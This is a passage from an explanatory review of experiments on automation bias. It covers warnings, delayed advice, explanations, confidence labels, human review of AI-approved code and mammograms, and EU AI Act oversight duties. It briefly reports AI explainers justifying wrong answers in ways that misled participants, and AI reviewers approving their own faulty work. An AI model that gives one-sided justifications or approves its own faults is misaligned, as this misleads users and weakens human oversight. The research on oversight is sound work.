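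The main problem does not seem to have been that students were unaware of the AI's errors. Those who saw no figure followed the wrong advice most often, yet they later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than either informed group's estimate.

### Specific and general warnings

The warning with a figure had a larger effect than the general one, but no experiment compared the two directly, and they were tested on different kinds of participants. Telling people that 80% of recommendations were correct was just as specific as telling them that 20% were wrong, and the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song (2020, 2023), in which people who saw an accuracy figure accepted less of an AI's advice, whether the figure was a success rate or an error rate.

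A warning might be more useful if it described where the AI fails. The AI in the diagnosis task failed on only one kind of image, and people who knew this could have checked those images closely and accepted the AI's answers on the rest. But according to Vicente and Matute, participants in a study by Vered and colleagues (2023) followed an AI's wrong recommendations even after the researchers told them about its limitations and possible sources of error and said they could overrule it.

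*Check the box!* (2023), an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, is more informative about checking because software logged participants' clicks, the pages they visited and the time they spent. The 93 participants, mostly students, chose five out of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers planted three wrong ratings for each job, which participants could discover only by opening an applicant's details.

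People checked more than those given basic instructions when they read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. This message did not increase checking compared with basic instructions. Both messages told people to verify, so that instruction alone can't explain the difference. People may have needed a reason to expect that checking would find errors. However, the warned group also read more about how the AI worked, and each group had only about 30 people.

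Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly too, but the abstract reports no matching improvement in the applicants they chose.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Another approach is to delay the AI's advice so that people have to think first. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people untrained in identifying faces. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

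In the first of three experiments, 80 participants saw the AI's answer automatically on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the rest. They asked to see it only 26.5% of the time. Making the advice optional left them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant. Overall accuracy barely changed. Participants followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

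In the second experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's answer. For half the pairs of faces, they could also ask to see the AI's similarity score. They asked for it on 19.9% of the AI's wrong answers and 12.0% of its right ones, so their doubts were partly justified. But they followed the AI less often after asking, which made them less accurate when the AI was right.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but at the cost of making less use of right ones. Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well. Its 86 participants first answered alone in one condition, and the AI's answer appeared only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their answer. In another condition, the AI's answer appeared from the start. The results look different when they include the pairs on which the AI agreed and so stayed silent:

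| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 6% | 4% |
| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice rejected less of its correct advice and shared more of its mistakes, the opposite of what the design was meant to achieve. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, 26% of their first answers contained the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. In another 12% of these cases, they were right at first but switched after the AI disagreed. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

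Kokje and colleagues describe participants as sceptical because participants kept their own answer in more than half of their disagreements with the AI. But that scepticism doesn't protect them when they and the AI make the same mistake.

### Passages and explanations

People may check better if they can see the evidence more easily. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the US public judge AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers included facts, such as where a study took place, and summaries of its findings. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Depending on their group, participants could open the full article, three passages chosen by simple word matching, or an explanation by a language model.

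The first two rows of this table follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Judged correctly overall | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

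The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People who were given explanations accepted well over half of the AI's wrong answers. They trusted the AI more than the other groups did, but they did not trust the supporting information more.

These explanations were unusually likely to mislead. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against them anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so the explanation worked as a second approval from a system strongly biased towards agreeing. A model told to look for errors would probably mislead people less often. But someone who asks a chatbot to explain why its own answer is right may get a similarly biased explanation.

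All three groups judged simple facts about equally well, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Three short passages may leave out something a reader needs to confirm a summary, which would also explain why people with passages rejected more correct answers.

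Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which participants had opened too little of the supporting information, and replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little. The experiment therefore shows how well people judge answers after opening the evidence, but not whether short passages make them more willing to open it.

### Confidence labels and source icons

A chatbot can also signal how reliable its answer is. *When Should I Trust This?* showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons, a confidence label or a percentage. The researchers independently varied whether the answer was right and whether the stated confidence was high or low.

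Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Answers with low confidence averaged 3.62, compared with 3.77 for high confidence, an equally small difference. Low confidence lowered ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. A label that appeared mostly on wrong answers would be more useful, but people who respond this weakly would still rate many of those answers as fairly accurate.

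The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it cannot show whether the signals changed how much people check. Interviews with eight AI users suggest that the signals could lead people to check more or less. One said a confidence signal would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another treated high confidence as another form of approval, taking it to mean that the AI had already double-checked, and saw no need to do so again.

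In the survey that accompanied the experiment, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking. People more often searched online or read the sources. About 39% said they double-checked because a subject was important or high-stakes.

### Whether more effort leads to better decisions

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. It concludes that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that getting people to put more effort into verification is more promising.

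The conclusion about explanations has fairly good support. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Experts may not benefit either. In a study of 92 radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), neither visual explanations nor positive or negative information about AI significantly affected diagnoses overall.

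The evidence that checking more improves decisions is weaker. It comes mostly from *Check the box!*, where participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and careful or capable people may do both. The experiment showed that a warning increased checking, but it did not show that the extra checking improved decisions. In the life-support simulation, people followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed.

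Better support comes from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Analyzed together, these methods reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, and people did about equally well when the AI was right. However, Romeo and Conti report that people liked these methods less and that those who enjoy mental effort benefited more. Kokje and colleagues add that the combined results make it hard to tell whether asking for advice worked by itself.

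The review does not combine the studies' results into an overall estimate. It also excluded conference proceedings, and Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their search missed several relevant studies.

### Checks that non-experts can use

A reminder to be careful may persuade people that a fault is more likely, but it doesn't lower the cost of a check or make it more likely to find the fault. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a novice who found 20% of faults saved only about 4 by checking an approved item, at a cost of 10. If a warning persuaded this novice to check everything, they would lose about 6 an item. Checking would be worthwhile if its cost fell below about 4, or if it still cost 10 but found at least 56% of the faults.

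The retrieved passages made checking easier. They cut the time per judgement by more than a quarter compared with the full article, with no significant loss of accuracy, and comparing an answer with a paragraph takes no training in ecology. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who had 731 people solve mazes with an AI. Explanations could reduce overreliance, but mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. People seem to use an explanation when it saves them enough work.

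Giving non-experts the knowledge they lack may also help. According to Romeo and Conti's review, Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave non-experts relevant financial knowledge while they assessed loans with an AI, and the participants relied less on its wrong predictions. The experiment had only 40 participants, and the review doesn't mention whether they also relied less on correct predictions. Experiencing an AI's failures increased checking in the life-support simulation, but this may be harder to arrange for non-experts because someone has to point the failures out to them.

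None of these experiments compared a reminder with an easier check among people who could not judge the work themselves. For the owner of an AI-built login page, the reminder would be a warning that AI code often has security flaws. The easier check could be a ready-made test that the owner runs without reading any code. It would try to get in without a password and report in plain words whether it succeeded. But it would find only the flaws it was designed to look for, and an owner whose page passed might take that as approval of the whole page.

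## Human review of AI-approved work at large scale

A company that merges thousands of AI-written code changes a month can't examine all of them closely, so it has to decide how much AI-approved work to leave unchecked. The risk depends on how often the AI approves faulty work and how much people check.

### Faults that get past both reviews

Suppose an organisation produces *N* pieces of work, and a share *e* of them is faulty. An AI reviewer approves a share *a* of the faulty ones. People then check a share *v* of the approved work, with detection rate *d*. If the organisation fixes every fault that the AI or a person catches, the number it releases is

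*N* × *e* × *a* × (1 − *v* × *d*).

Take 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are faulty, and people who find 60% of the faults in the work they check:

| AI reviewer | Share people check | Faults released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 |
| None | 20% | 440 |
| Approves 20% of faulty work | 20% of approved work | 88 |
| Approves 80% of faulty work | 20% of approved work | 352 |

Even the lenient AI reduces faults if people would have checked only 20% of the work without it. It can increase faults only if people check less because of it. If they would otherwise have checked everything, it increases faults when *a* exceeds (1 − *d*) / (1 − *v* × *d*), which is about 45% here.

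That threshold depends heavily on who would have done the checking. It is about 83% for novices who find 20% of faults, but only about 12% for experts who find 90%, so even a fairly strict AI is a poor replacement for most of the experts' checks.

### Shared blind spots

Some AI reviewers approve far more than 45% of faulty work, especially when the work is their own, because the gaps in knowledge that caused the faults also keep them from noticing the faults. Jin and colleagues found that small models judging their own answers approved 71% of the faulty ones on average. At that rate, 312 faults would get through in the example.

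Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each approved 20% of faulty work and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 4% of it, and released faults would fall from 88 to about 18. But if neither could detect 15% of the faults, about 67 would still be released. Even together, the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested would have missed about 9% of the flaws.

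People can also miss the same faults that an AI misses. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, almost nobody protected their program against forged requests, with or without AI. The detection rate *d* may therefore be lower for faults that an AI leaves behind.

Faults are also rarer in approved work. If the stricter AI approves all the sound work, people find one fault in every 160 checks, compared with one in 33 without AI. Someone who almost never finds a fault may start looking at faults without noticing them, as a few participants in the life-support simulation seem to have done.

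A fall in *d* matters most where people check a lot. If *d* halved to 30%, the faults released with the stricter AI would rise only from 88 to 94 when people check a fifth of the approved work, but from 40 to 70 when they check all of it. An organisation that checks a random fifth of approved work can't remove more than a fifth of the approved faults, however good its reviewers are. To remove more without checking more, it has to select work that is more likely to contain faults.

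### Breast screening with fewer readings

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that used AI to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI rated the risk in each scan. Two radiologists still read the high-risk scans, but only one read the others. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

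| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* puts the cut in radiologists' reading workload at 44%. That fits the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which says about 90% of scans went to a single reader. One reading for 90% of scans and two for the rest averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a cut of about 45%.

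The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but the one in the second row is not. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, yet only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up later. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still help. The position paper describes the extra detection as a benefit because most of these cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

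The trial shows that AI can replace many second readings without an apparent loss. But a specialist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that people can stop checking what an AI approves.

A larger German study shows what specialists did with scans that an AI had explicitly labelled "normal". Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the scans of 461,818 women, each read by two radiologists. The AI assessed every scan, but radiologists saw its label only if they chose to use the AI's viewing software. This table covers the scans it labelled normal:

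| | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Scans labelled normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a group of radiologists for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

Radiologists questioned "normal" scans about equally often in both columns, which suggests the label did not stop them from looking. But they found cancer in these scans only about half as often when the label was visible. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the scans in the two columns may have differed.

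Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on scans with no label. Nobody measured reading times without the software, and normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway.

If the label caused the whole gap, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. The same software also warned radiologists when they had cleared a scan that it rated highly suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of these warnings, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software than without it.

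Checking the approved scans therefore found few cancers for the time it took. Radiologists took 39 seconds on average to read a scan, so reading all 154,891 once takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the approved scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Whether 84 hours is too much depends on what else radiologists could do with the time.

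An alternative is to hide the AI's opinion until the radiologists have given theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a scan for discussion even if neither had flagged it. This design prevents the AI from reassuring the radiologists that a scan is clear, but both must still read every scan.

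### Code review after output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that reduced human checking much further. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. Among the 564 regularly active developers, out of 802 in the data, the average rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

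| Share of code changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

People still did more reviewing in total. If the earlier percentages held in early 2025, they reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

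These figures don't show that AI approval made individual reviewers complacent. Among changes by the same author in the same month, people reviewed AI-written changes about as often as other changes and wrote about 9% more comments on them. Reviewers had too much to read, and late in the study the company, rather than each reviewer, decided that an AI's automatic approval was enough for some changes.

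The share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality but is weak evidence about security. Developers usually reverse a change when they notice it broke something. If insecure code works, they have no reason to reverse it until an attacker or a security test exposes the flaw, and even then they may repair the code instead. Having fewer people read the code also reduces the chances that someone will notice the problem.

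He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to submit bug fixes than new features within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change. They were not, but many security flaws take longer to find. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. Even if the rate of faults stayed the same, a developer whose output doubled would produce twice as many.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

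Among people who run fleets of coding agents, the share of changes that received a review fell below 30%. Only about half of their changes had received one in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so part of the difference came from older habits.

### Teachers who reviewed an AI's grades

The company's records show how much people reviewed, but not whether they treated an AI's judgement differently from a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, then graded it themselves. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the right ones.

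The 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5. This table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair one, on average:

| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
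| The 5 was too low | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| The 5 was too high | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too low, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22% after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

A grade that is too high resembles a wrong approval more than a grade that is too low does, because it gives credit for mostly wrong work. On this interpretation, the experiment found no sign that people accept wrong approval more readily from an AI than from a person. But the estimate is imprecise, and the effect could be as large as the one for low grades. The experiment also had no group without a suggested grade, and it did not record whether teachers used the list.

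Perceived ability is a doubtful explanation for why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred because they saw it as able and responsible. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, and they gave these ratings after grading.

*AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's article about the research, emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap. All the participants were teachers, and the task needed little more than counting, so the results don't show how non-experts would compare with experts.

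### When to show people the AI's assessment

An organisation can let an AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to divide the cases. For each probability *x* that the AI can assign to a statement being true, they measured how often people who saw that figure decided correctly. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so people should decide only at values of *x* where they are right more often than that.

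They tried this on true-or-false statements drawn from Wikipedia. The participants were ordinary US adults, who earned more for accurate answers and could click a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. In the first stage, 1,501 people did better than the AI when it put the probability between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident. The second stage compared several arrangements, with these results:

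| Who decided | Did people see the AI's estimate? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% |
| People | Yes | 72.3% |
| The AI | – | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases worked best, and showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain ones added almost nothing.

In the second stage, when people decided every case, they clicked the search link to check about 42% of statements if they could not see the AI's estimate and 37% if they could. The drop was largest, at 8.0 percentage points, for statements the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, which amounts to approval. It was 3.9 points for statements rated less than 25% likely and 1.9 points for those in between.

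In this experiment, approval from an AI made non-experts check less. It may also have reduced checking more than an equally confident rejection did, but that difference could be due to chance. The lost checking seems to have done little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the information participants gathered for themselves about the approved statements would have led to the right answer only 0.3 points less often, which could also be due to chance. Participants were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's estimates.

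Participants' larger problem was relying on the AI too little. When they said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the error to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, rather than to distrust of the AI.

In an earlier experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists also gave AI too little weight, but the main problem there was that they distrusted it. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, which is a mistake when both are based on the same features of a scan. The results likewise support giving most cases either to a person or to the AI alone, and few to a person with the AI's help.

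People have less to add as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues combined participants' earlier behaviour with new estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol made using web search. They predict that the model alone would be right on 86.4% of statements, and that giving people the 13.9% of cases where they should do better than the model would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision after seeing the model's estimates.

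These results depend on the AI giving accurate probabilities. If a chatbot only says that a login page is secure, its answer doesn't help people decide which approvals to check. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas releasing a security flaw can be far worse than delaying sound code. An organisation facing that risk should have people review more of the approved cases than it would if accuracy were its only concern.

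### What European law requires

Human review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who gets an unfair grade may want to appeal to a person, and the law may require human oversight whether or not it improves the average decision.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable overseers to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

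These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as grading students and screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant is generally not a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not normally protect the customers of a website whose owner relied on such an assistant.

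Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. Warnings had mixed effects in experiments. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites Tesla's president at the time, who wrote that he had grown so comfortable with the company's Autopilot that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He knew the risk, since he added that this was "not a recommended use". Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand and regular reviews of how organisations use automated systems.

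The Act also sets no minimum share of outputs that people must check or of faults they must find. An organisation could train its reviewers about automation bias and still give them too little time to check properly.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Separate verification matters because the student pairs who worked together in Skitka's flight simulator did no better than people flying alone.
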